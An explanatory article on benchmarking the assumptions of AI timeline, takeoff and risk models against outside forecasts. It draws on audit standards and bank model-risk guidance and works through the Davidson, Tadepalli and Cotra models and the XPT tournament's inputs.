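# Checking the assumptions of AI forecasts and risk models against outside forecasts

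## Assumptions, outside forecasts and the ways of comparing them

A forecasting model is a set of equations that estimates something in the future from numbers about the present and guesses about how they will change. Researchers use such models to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, how it will affect economic growth, and how much harm people might do with it. The model's inputs are called parameters, and they include the yearly growth of spending on training AI systems and the share of research work that AI can take over. Some parameters can be measured, but others describe systems that nobody has built yet, so the modeller has to guess them.

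Analysts defend such guesses, and critics attack them, by citing what other people expect. An outside forecast is a forecast or projection by people who didn't build the model. Benchmarking an assumption means comparing it with outside forecasts of the same quantity. An anchor is an outside figure that a modeller uses to set or defend an assumption.

The word "benchmark" can be confusing because AI researchers also use it for their tests of AI systems. These tests, called capability benchmarks, measure a system, whereas benchmarking an assumption means checking a number in a forecast or risk model. Both can appear in the same risk analysis. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it.

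### Why the parameters stay open

A model of AI "takeoff" shows how much can hang on a guess. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, from AI that could readily automate all of them. The core of the calculation is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) that training the more capable AI would take. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a sum:

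growth of effective compute = growth of software quality + growth of computation per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing it takes eight years. But he considers about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which would take two to sixteen years at the same speed. Nobody could have measured the distance in 2023, because neither endpoint existed.

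Short records are another reason. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many very large AI models developers will have trained by 2028, often sets its uncertainty ranges from only six data points. One influential parameter, the largest model share, was 0.46 in 2020 and 0.1 in 2024. Unpublished data are a further reason. For *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed to know what share of AI research AI systems can already do. Staff at the AI company Anthropic had sorted their own research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but they published only the totals, so he had to infer the share's growth from other data and four added assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will fully automate coding and what follows. The project acknowledges that only some of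 the model's parameter values rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

### Scenarios, forecasts and risk models

A scenario is a coherent story of what might happen, and it doesn't need a probability. The Centre for Future Generations began its AI scenarios by listing 25 parameters that could shape how the technology develops, much as climate scientists and the oil company Shell begin theirs. Scenarios are useful even when people disagree about how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners prepare for contingencies whose odds they still dispute.

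A forecast gives a probability for a stated event, or a spread of probabilities over the possible values of a date or quantity. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. An uncertainty interval is the range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, so an 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

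A risk model combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In Touzet and colleagues' method, analysts first map the chain of events that leads from a hazard to an injury or a loss, then estimate how likely each link is and how severe the outcome would be. Touzet and colleagues call each chain a "scenario", which is narrower than a story about the future of AI. They say analysts can check these estimates against evidence that includes expert forecasts, incident records and uplift studies, which measure how much more people can achieve with AI.

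Some outside forecasts come from surveys in which AI researchers give dates or probabilities. Others come from prediction markets and crowd platforms such as Metaculus, which pool participants' judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Both include superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. In structured elicitation, experts give numbers and uncertainty ranges by following a fixed procedure. Research groups such as METR and Epoch AI measure trends that others extrapolate, and government bodies project electricity demand and economic growth. Modellers also borrow from one another. Sarma and colleagues also count large technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast, though a circular one, because the biggest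 spenders also tend to make the boldest predictions.

### Four uses of an outside forecast

The simplest way to use an outside figure is to adopt it as an input. Tadepalli needed a number for how easily AI labour and human labour can replace each other in research, and took 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy. This is harder when the available figures conflict. To estimate the growth of computing power, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* used subjective weights to combine a historical growth rate with another researcher's noticeably different forecast. Once a modeller has taken a number from a source, comparing that number with the same source can't test whether it is right.

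A modeller can instead estimate a figure independently and compare it with the outside one. A model's overall result can be compared in the same way. Davidson reports a median date of 2043 for AI able to do roughly all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 in the earlier biological anchors model, which is based on the computing power of the human brain. Both calculations use the same assumptions about how much compute such AI would need, so Davidson attributes the ten-year gap to other factors: higher spending, AI speeding up its own development, and the use of vast computing power to run the finished systems.

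Comparing inputs shows where a model's assumptions differ from outside forecasts, but not whether the difference affects the model's results. To find that out, an analyst replaces the modeller's figure with the outside one and reruns the model. Davidson and the AI Futures Project both published interactive versions of their models that let any reader do this.

The most drastic use is to discard model runs that contradict the outside forecast. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst runs a model thousands of times, drawing each parameter at random from its range on every run. If an outside forecast gives a range for some quantity, the analyst can discard every run that falls outside it. Climate scientists have a well-developed related method called constraining, which generally means keeping or favouring the runs that fit outside evidence. For example, *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal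 mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) uses "calibrated, constrained" sets of runs from a simple climate model. Constraining is needed because, as *GCMagicc v1* (2026) notes, individual climate models sometimes fall outside the 5–95% warming ranges assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draw on observations and ancient climates as well as on models. GCMagicc's own projections match those ranges by construction, so the match does not confirm them.

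No AI forecast has the authority of an IPCC range. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks both resolved forecasts for checking calibration and independent validation of its influential models. Discarding model runs because they disagree with an AI forecast means trusting the forecast more than the model, which usually seems hard to justify.

Excluding runs also shifts parameters unintentionally. Davidson's simulation excluded runs that combined a low requirement for training human-level AI with a large distance still to cover, because the distance cannot exceed what remains. The exclusion was sensible, but it lowered the median distance from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3 and shortened the median takeoff from five years to four.

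### A comparison step by step

An invented example can carry the procedure. A bank expects 1,000 AI-assisted attacks on its systems in a year, assumes that 5% succeed, and puts the damage at $200,000 per success. Its expected yearly loss is

1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million.

A panel of outside experts estimates the success rate at 8%. Using that figure instead of the bank's own gives a loss of $16 million.

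The bank has to state its assumption exactly before anyone argues over the extra $6 million. The 5% might refer to all attempts or only to those that get past the email filter, and "success" might mean that an intruder logged in or that money left an account. Readers of published AI forecasts can also easily mistake a model's output for its author's opinion. Davidson's simulation gives a 90th percentile of 12.5 years for takeoff, but his own 90th percentile is 20 years, after adjusting by eye for what the model leaves out.

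The next step is to match the assumption's definition, date and unit to those of the outside question. A difference in units can make similar figures look far apart or hide a real disagreement. Tadepalli cites one source in which staff at the AI company OpenAI grow by 0.85 "log points" a year and another in which staff at AI laboratories grow by roughly 140% a year. These rates are nearly equal, because 0.85 log points means multiplying by about 2.3 each year and 140% growth means multiplying by 2.4. Any conditions also need to match. Davidson's takeoff times apply only if full automation arrives by 2100, so they are not directly comparable with a forecast that lacks that condition.

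The many definitions of "advanced AI" cause the most trouble. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to what a system can do, such as most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when products use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. They observe that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

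Once the questions match, the comparison should cover whole distributions. Suppose the bank's range is 2% to 12% and the panel's is 3% to 20%. The medians differ, but each lies well inside the other side's range, so the two hardly disagree. If the bank's range were 4% to 6%, the panel's forecast would be a reason to doubt the bank's confidence as well as its median. Comparing only medians is especially misleading when a distribution is lopsided. Eli Lifland, one of the builders of the AI Futures Model, gives his overall timeline a median of mid-2032, with a 10th percentile only five years earlier and a 90th percentile in 2085, so another forecaster could share his median and disagree with nearly all the rest of his forecast.

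Tadepalli studies a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. One condition is that each doubling of research effort must more than double the efficiency of AI, which he expresses as a ratio that has to exceed 1. He estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The published estimates he compares it with include 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The intervals overlap heavily, but the disagreement still matters because the central values fall on both sides of 1. The definitions also don't quite match, since his ratio rests mainly on the cost of running AI systems, while earlier estimates for language models use the cost of training them.

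Whether a gap deserves attention depends on how much it changes the result. The simplest form of sensitivity analysis measures this by changing one input at a time. In the bank's case, raising the success rate from 5% to 8% raises the loss by 60%. Suppose the bank also counts $100 of staff time for each of the 950 failed attacks, which adds $95,000, and the panel estimates $300. Using the panel's figure would triple the staff cost but raise the total by less than 2%, so the bank can keep its own estimate.

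Tadepalli's model shows the same contrast with real parameters. Besides the efficiency condition, it has a capability condition, which is also a ratio that must exceed 1. This ratio depends on growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. At his central values the capability ratio is 3.45, and halving the growth of the time horizon would lower it to about 1.7, still well above the threshold. Lowering efficiency growth from 0.92 to 0.80 log points a year would reduce the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.93 and reverse the conclusion. Across 200,000 simulated draws, he finds that knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing time-horizon growth exactly would remove almost none. Those shares hold only for the input ranges he used,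 so the simulation would need to be rerun for an outside forecast far beyond them. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs belong together. The panel may have arrived at 8% because it had smaller, easier targets in mind, with damage of $125,000 per success. Its total would then be 1,000 × 0.08 × $125,000, or $10 million, the same as the bank's, even though the two disagree on both inputs. The $16 million combines the panel's 8% with the bank's figure for damage per success, and neither the panel nor the bank believes that combination.

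The last step is to explain the gap or correct it. The bank might keep its 5% because its own records show that rate and the panel never saw them, which is a good reason partly because somebody can check the records. It might instead move to 8%, or widen its range to include both figures. How much effort the choice deserves depends on the decision at stake. If the bank will tolerate a loss of up to $20 million, either figure leads to the same action, but if its limit is $12 million, the action depends on which success rate it uses. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators would compare the estimated loss with limits fixed in advance, after an independent audit of the model.

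Sometimes a modeller suspects an error but cannot trace it to any one parameter. The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI that codes better than the best humans. Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he could not identify, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He has made a smaller adjustment of the same kind to the new model.

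## What auditors and regulators ask of a comparison with outside forecasts

Accountants and bankers were judging uncertain numbers long before anyone modeled AI timelines. Auditing standards and bank regulators' guidance explain when an outside figure counts as evidence and how much weight to give a match with it. Neither is binding on people who publish forecasts of AI progress, but those forecasters mostly have to work out the same questions for themselves.

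### How auditors test an estimate

An accounting estimate is a figure in a company's accounts that nobody can measure exactly, such as the amount customers owe but will never pay. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for auditing these estimates in *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, which took effect for accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, has adopted it as ASA 540. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies in the United States, has very similar rules in *AS 2501*.

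Under both standards, the auditor can test how management made the estimate, build an independent estimate, look at what happened after the accounting date, or combine these approaches. Suppose customers owe a company $50 million on December 31, and the company expects to lose $2 million of that. The auditor could check the payment records and the assumed default rate. She could also use industry default rates to work out her own range, say $1.6 million to $2.5 million, and see whether the company's figure falls inside it. Or she could wait until late February and find that customers have paid $47 million and that one owing $1.2 million has gone bankrupt.

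Later events are evidence about an estimate only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the accounting date. The bankrupt customer was probably already failing in December, so its bankruptcy is evidence about the December estimate. A January fire at a healthy customer's factory would be little evidence about that estimate. AS 2501 also warns that circumstances are more likely to have changed as more time passes.

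When auditors test how management produced an estimate, they concentrate on the significant assumptions. The PCAOB gives examples of what usually makes an assumption significant: a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, it is open to manipulation or bias, it relies on unobservable data, or it depends on what the company intends and is able to do. Many parameters of AI timeline models would meet at least two of these criteria.

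The auditor has to judge these assumptions together as well as individually. For example, Davidson's eight-year takeoff comes from dividing a distance of 4 orders of magnitude by a speed of 0.5 a year. A modeller who put the distance at 3 would get six years, and one who put the speed at 0.7 would get 5.7. Each choice might be defensible, but together they give 4.3 years, little more than half the original figure. ISA 540 requires the auditor to consider whether management's judgements point to bias even when each of them is reasonable.

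The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on auditing estimates warns that auditors can also be biased, staying too close to management's figure and giving too much weight to evidence that confirms it. ISA 540 addresses this risk by forbidding them to design tests that favour supporting evidence or leave out contradictory evidence. An auditor who checks an AI model against three published forecasts but leaves out two others that disagree would break this rule.

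An auditor making an independent estimate may use the company's own data, methods or assumptions, but she has to test them as she would when reviewing the company's calculation. If her estimate is a range, it may include only outcomes that she considers reasonable and can support with evidence. Otherwise she could approve almost any figure by making the range wide enough.

### When an outside figure counts as evidence

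AS 2501 requires an auditor who takes an assumption from a third party to evaluate whether it is relevant and reliable, even if the source is reputable. Under ISA 540, she must meet the requirements of ISA 500, the general international standard on audit evidence, wherever the information comes from. ISA 540 also requires her to check whether management correctly understood the data it used. The equivalent misunderstanding in an AI forecast or risk model would be to treat a forecast of when a capability will first exist as a forecast of when businesses will widely use it.

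ISA 500 is under revision. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026. The board aims to finish the new standard in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), so the existing text applies for now.

The PCAOB's most detailed rules on outside figures concern pricing services, companies that sell estimates of what financial assets are worth. To judge reliability, the auditor considers how much experience the service has with that type of asset, whether its method fits the accounting rules, and whether the company under audit can influence the service. Relevance depends on how close the evidence is to the asset being valued. The best evidence is a quoted price for an identical asset in an active market. If the service used prices of similar assets, the auditor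 has to examine how it found them and why it considers them comparable. If nobody has traded anything similar recently, the auditor has to examine the service's method and inputs.

These distinctions apply quite well to AI forecasts. Suppose a modeller assumes that spending on training will triple each year. The closest match available is a forecast of that same spending. A forecast of technology companies' total investment in data centres is more like the price of a similar asset, because the modeller has to argue that the two will grow together. A survey's predicted date for artificial general intelligence is a weaker match still. The date might depend on respondents' views about spending, but nobody can recover those views from it.

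### Benchmarks and outcomes in bank guidance

Banks use statistical models to price securities and estimate loan losses. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on checking such models. The Federal Reserve's version is widely known as SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) defined benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models, inside or outside the bank. A bank might compare its credit model with a vendor's, or a fast pricing model with a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day.

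Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to investigate a gap between a model's output and the benchmark by finding out where it came from and whether it was within the range expected for such a comparison. The bank might then revise the model, but it didn't have to assume the model was wrong, because the benchmark is itself "an alternative prediction" and may differ only because it uses other data or methods. A close match counted in the model's favour, although the OCC warned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

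Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses a period that the modeller did not use to build the model. A value-at-risk model, for example, might estimate the trading loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three larger losses. If the bank sees ten, the model has probably understated the risk, and a comparison with rival banks' models would miss this if they all gave the same estimate.

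Benchmarks can be wrong for the same reasons as the model they are supposed to check. A U.S. Bank presentation quotes another Federal Reserve letter, SR 15-18, under which a benchmark model that a bank uses to arrive at its final estimates should go through model risk management too. For AI, this would mean examining the outside forecast about as carefully as the assumption. That seems right, at least when the modeller intends to change the assumption because of the forecast.

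The 2011 guidance also covered overrides, in which people replace a model's output with their own judgement. It told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track the results, since overrides that consistently do better than the model suggest that it needs revision. AI forecasters override their models too. Lifland did so when he set his own median later than the one from the AI Futures Project's earlier model, and Davidson did so when he made an adjustment by eye. Few people have kept a systematic record of whether such adjustments help, though keeping one would take little effort.

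On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is much less specific about benchmarking. It mentions comparison with other models only as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, and gives neither a definition nor a procedure for dealing with gaps. It also drops the explicit warning about false comfort. Outcomes analysis still has its own heading and is recommended particularly for models that depend on expert judgement. The guidance also says banks should consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods and could therefore fail together.

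The new guidance is advisory, even for banks. The Federal Reserve describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promises a separate request for information on how banks use them.

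That exclusion covers AI systems as tools, so a bank's statistical model of how AI will affect its borrowers could still be in scope. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, so a takeoff estimate that divides a distance by a speed would probably not count as a model, even if a lot depended on the answer.

### Risk models and timeline models of AI

Touzet and colleagues note that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. They add that it is still unsettled for AI who builds the models, who audits them, how the results are shared, and which international bodies set the standards. They propose independent audits of risk models, under which developers would have to account for links between uncertain events, and the results would count towards permission to deploy a system.

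An audit like this would examine a forecasting assumption only if the estimated harm depends on it. If a developer assumes that 10,000 criminals will use AI tools next year when estimating harm from cyberattacks, the auditor would have to ask where that number comes from. She would have no reason to examine a research group's published forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, unless the developer had used that date in its risk model.

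Sarma and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, address the models that such an audit would miss. They think the field lacks lasting, independent validation of its influential models of AI timelines and takeoff, and they want institutions to provide it. Outsiders have sometimes examined a single model, as one critic did with the timeline model behind the AI 2027 scenario, but that depends on somebody having the time and interest.

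Sarma and colleagues propose validation similar to the scrutiny of climate models and macroeconomic projections. Reviewers would look for weaknesses in a model's core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare its predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives. The reviewing institutions should be independent of the organisations whose future they forecast. Universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships would share the work, so that it does not depend on one institution's survival or point of view.

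This recommendation covers much of what an auditor does. But auditors also follow a standard that specifies how much evidence they need and what to do if they can't get it, and Sarma and colleagues' summary sets no comparable threshold for a timeline model. Two reviewers could therefore run the same sensitivity analysis, find that one guess determines the result, and disagree about whether the model passed.

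### Auditing without a market price or a later event

Much of the procedure auditors use to test how management made an estimate would also work for an AI model. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, find the assumptions that strongly affect the result, and see whether they are consistent with one another. In Tadepalli's model, the reviewer would spend her time on efficiency growth, the decisive input, and very little on growth in the time horizon. The 2011 bank guidance also recommended varying several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions. This is especially useful for timeline models because spending, research progress and automation can all reinforce one another.

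The PCAOB's rules on a company's intentions could work well for spending assumptions. When an estimate depends on what a company plans to do, the auditor considers whether it has carried out its past plans, what its budgets and minutes show, and why it chose this course. The auditor also checks whether the company can afford the plan, whether laws or contracts could prevent it, and whether any other firms it needs have committed to it. A reviewer of a timeline model could ask whether AI developers spent what they announced last year, and whether chipmakers and electricity suppliers have signed contracts for the next expansion. These checks would test the assumption better than finding another forecaster who expects the same growth.

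Unlike an auditor, an outside reviewer of an AI forecast usually can't ask to see the budgets. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI laboratories hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research. They suggest that the laboratories share these data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Banks had a similar problem with models bought from vendors who kept the code secret. Under the 2011 guidance, they were to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking in such cases. These methods are a sensible second best, though they can't show whether the hidden data are right.

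An independent estimate is harder to rely on when the asset has no market price. If nobody has traded the asset recently, PCAOB rules require the auditor to examine the method and inputs behind the outside valuation. The comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, because it gives the auditor a second set of assumptions to test. A reviewer who uses an outside forecast of AI progress is in the same position, because future AI capabilities have no market price either.

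The rule on ranges is even harder to satisfy. The distances that Davidson considered plausible allowed takeoffs lasting from two to sixteen years. A reviewer who accepted the whole range would pass a model that gave three years and another that gave fifteen. She would need evidence that did not exist in 2023 to narrow it. A reviewer can therefore use an independent range to catch an extreme assumption, or one with an implausibly small margin of error, but often can't use it to distinguish a good guess from an ordinary one.

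Auditors can often check an accounting estimate against later events, because the estimate describes conditions on a past date and new information about them arrives before the auditor signs the report. For a forecast made in 2026 about 2035, that check may not be possible for nine years. For long-range bank models, the 2011 guidance recommended tests over shorter periods and "early warning" measures soon after a model came into use, to complement back-testing over the full period rather than replace it.

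Davidson's calculation shows that a short test can check how fast effective compute grows, but not how much growth full automation requires. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year for three years, exactly as a modeller had forecast, this supports the assumed speed, but full automation might still be two orders of magnitude away or eight. Three accurate years should therefore raise confidence in the final date by less than they seem to, because the annual measurements test the part of the model that was easiest to observe.

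Short tests are more useful for comparing versions of a model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that adjusted a model was supposed to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with what happened. If the new version did no better, the bank was to assume the model needed more work. The AI Futures Project has replaced one timeline model with another, so anyone could compare the two models' predictions for the next few years. The new model might still be wrong about the long run, but its builders would learn whether the added complexity had improved anything.

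Auditors also review earlier estimates, and where no outcome exists yet, ISA 540 lets them use a later re-estimate of the same quantity. AI forecasts provide many such re-estimates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large expert surveys conducted one year apart. A reviewer could infer that the figure is unstable and ask what had changed the respondents' minds, but could not conclude that the newer date was closer to the truth. A revision also doesn't prove that the first estimate was careless, since under ISA 540 auditors are not to fault a past judgement that was appropriate given what people knew at the time.

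An auditor who can't obtain enough evidence for an estimate must consider how that affects her opinion on the accounts, and she may be unable to approve them. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a bank that lacked the data to validate a model had to document this, tell the managers who used the results, and limit the risk in some other way. A reviewer of an AI model could likewise report that the evidence supports no verdict on a parameter. That would have been the accurate finding in 2023 for the distance in Davidson's model, whatever other forecasters had said about it.

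## Replacing a model's inputs with other people's forecasts

A reviewer who can't judge one parameter can replace the others with outside forecasts and rerun the model. In 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with one of the best-known models of AI timelines, using answers from the XPT, the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The model's median date moved by about 40 years. Reviewers can now check both sets of inputs against data on how developers have trained AI since then.

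### How the biological anchors model works

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when somebody could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI). She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

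Cotra began by asking how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she looked for comparable quantities in biology. She estimated how much computation a human brain performs and derived several guesses from it, which she called anchors. One is the total computation a brain does in a lifetime, and another is the total that nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Others start from the brain's computing power or from the amount of information in the human genome. The guess from computing power depends on how long an AI has to act before it learns whether it did well, so Cotra split it into versions, which brought the total to six anchors. She then weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude.

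The rest of the model estimates the effective compute of the largest training run in each later year by multiplying dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Davidson later added up the growth rates of these three quantities.

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution at or below this product. If the product reaches 10^30 in some year, and 30% of the distribution is at or below 10^30, the model gives a 30% chance that somebody can afford the computation by then.

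Cotra assumed that a company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. She guessed that an AI project could spend about $100 billion by 2040, which means doubling roughly every two years. After that she expected growth to slow until spending reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Overall, she had spending double every 2.5 years at first. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. These inputs gave a probability of about 46% for transformative AI by 2050. Her own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

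### Turning tournament answers into inputs

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other sources of catastrophic risk. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants revised their own forecasts and exchanged arguments in teams. The institute gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Because the answers to long-range questions may not be known for decades, it scored them with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

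Nobody in the tournament forecast Cotra's inputs as such. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, had to infer them from three questions about related quantities:

- how much the largest AI experiment would spend on computation by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor, for the same years
- how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012

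Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Five or six AI experts did, too few for a separate analysis.

The forecasters gave levels at particular dates, whereas the model needs rates. If a quantity grows from A to B in n years, its doubling time is

T = n × ln 2 / ln(B/A).

The superforecasters' median for spending in 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years from their medians for 2024 and 2050. At that rate, spending would double only 3.1 times in 26 years, which implies a 2050 median of about $300 million.

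Doubling times are easier to compare when converted to yearly multiples, using 2^(1/T) for a doubling time of T years. Doubling every 2.5 years means multiplying by 2^(1/2.5) = 1.32 each year, and doubling every 8.4 years means multiplying by 1.09. The formula also works for the time a price takes to halve, because a dollar buys twice as much at half the price.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
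|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years (×1.32 a year) | 8.4 years (×1.09 a year) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years (×1.32 a year) | 4.1 years (×1.18 a year) |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years (×1.22 to ×1.41 a year) | 1.6 years (×1.54 a year) |

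Replacing Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians lowered the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to about 60%. Hadshar translates this into a median of about 2090, but her companion article on the same tournament gives about 2080, so the exact year is unreliable.

She also tried extreme inputs. The most aggressive set combined the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the price of computation with their 95th percentiles for spending and efficiency. It gave 32% by 2050, still below Cotra's figure, while the most conservative set gave 7%. The experts' median answers gave about the same result as the superforecasters', but their most aggressive inputs gave 51%.

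The doubling time of spending made the most difference, followed by the halving time of prices. Spending grows about a thousandfold over 25 years at Cotra's initial rate and about eightfold at the superforecasters' rate, ignoring her ceiling. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to compensate.

Hadshar did not change the distribution of required computation, because the tournament had no question about it. This is a serious limitation, since the model is very sensitive to this input. She notes that if the requirement were low enough, even the superforecasters' figures would be consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

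### Questions that did not match

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched the model's inputs. The forecasters predicted chips' retail prices at release. Cotra thought large companies pay a third to a half of those prices, which would explain most of the gap between the starting figures. She also counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as arithmetic with fewer digits, which were irrelevant to the tournament's question. Her long-run disagreement with the forecasters was mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make computation much cheaper.

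Neither side had done much work on hardware prices. Cotra called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of the estimates in her report. On one tournament team, five of eight forecasters had used faulty data, and a participant complained that many people were predicting future prices worse than those already available. An auditor applying the PCAOB's reliability test would have rejected these forecasts, however good the forecasters' records were on other questions.

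Cotra expected the most expensive runs to be unpublished and to cost two to eight times as much as published ones. The tournament's question also covered unpublished runs, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their written reasons. Hadshar could not tell whether they had disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the question. Multiplying the forecasters' $35 million by eight gives $280 million, which is close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million but well below her main one.

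Many of the superforecasters started from current costs, which one team put at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. They pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and to a shortage of training text. Cotra instead started from what companies could afford if they had a good enough reason, and noted that Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash.

Her spending path after 2025 was also conditional on a company having already paid for a billion-dollar run and now seeing a chance of building a transformative model. The superforecasters' answers were unconditional, so they had to allow for futures in which AI disappoints investors and spending stalls. A model of when transformative AI arrives should mostly use forecasts of spending in the futures where it is close. Using an unconditional forecast instead probably makes the predicted date too late, even if the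 superforecasters gave a reasonable answer to the question they were asked.

The forecasts matched the model's inputs least closely for algorithms. The superforecasters predicted progress in image classification up to 2030, so Hadshar had to extend their forecasts through the rest of the century and apply them to AI in general. Cotra had used similar data but assumed a slower rate, because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve at a narrow task with a clear score. Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened the halving times by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same correction to the tournament's figure raised it from 1.6 to 2.72 years but barely changed the model's output.

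### Why the forecasters' own probability was lower

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. When the institute surveyed superforecasters after the tournament, their median probability was 3.75%.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. The model estimates when somebody could afford the computation, not when a working system will exist. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's real GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Very capable AI might exist for some time without causing such growth. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070.

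Differences between the groups don't explain much. The survey was completed by 78 superforecasters, and only about 30 answered the input questions, but when Hadshar kept only the tournament forecasts of people who also completed the survey, the model still gave 35%. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no teamwork, so people may have given it less thought.

The main reason is probably that the superforecasters didn't believe the model. Hadshar infers from their comments that they would have been unlikely to accept its assumptions, especially the distribution of required computation. Changing the inputs roughly halved the probability by 2050. The probability by 2070 would have to fall by a further factor of nine to get from 35% to 3.75%, so most of the disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters seems to come from the parts of the model that the exercise didn't change.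 Neither Cotra nor the superforecasters would therefore defend 2090 as a forecast.

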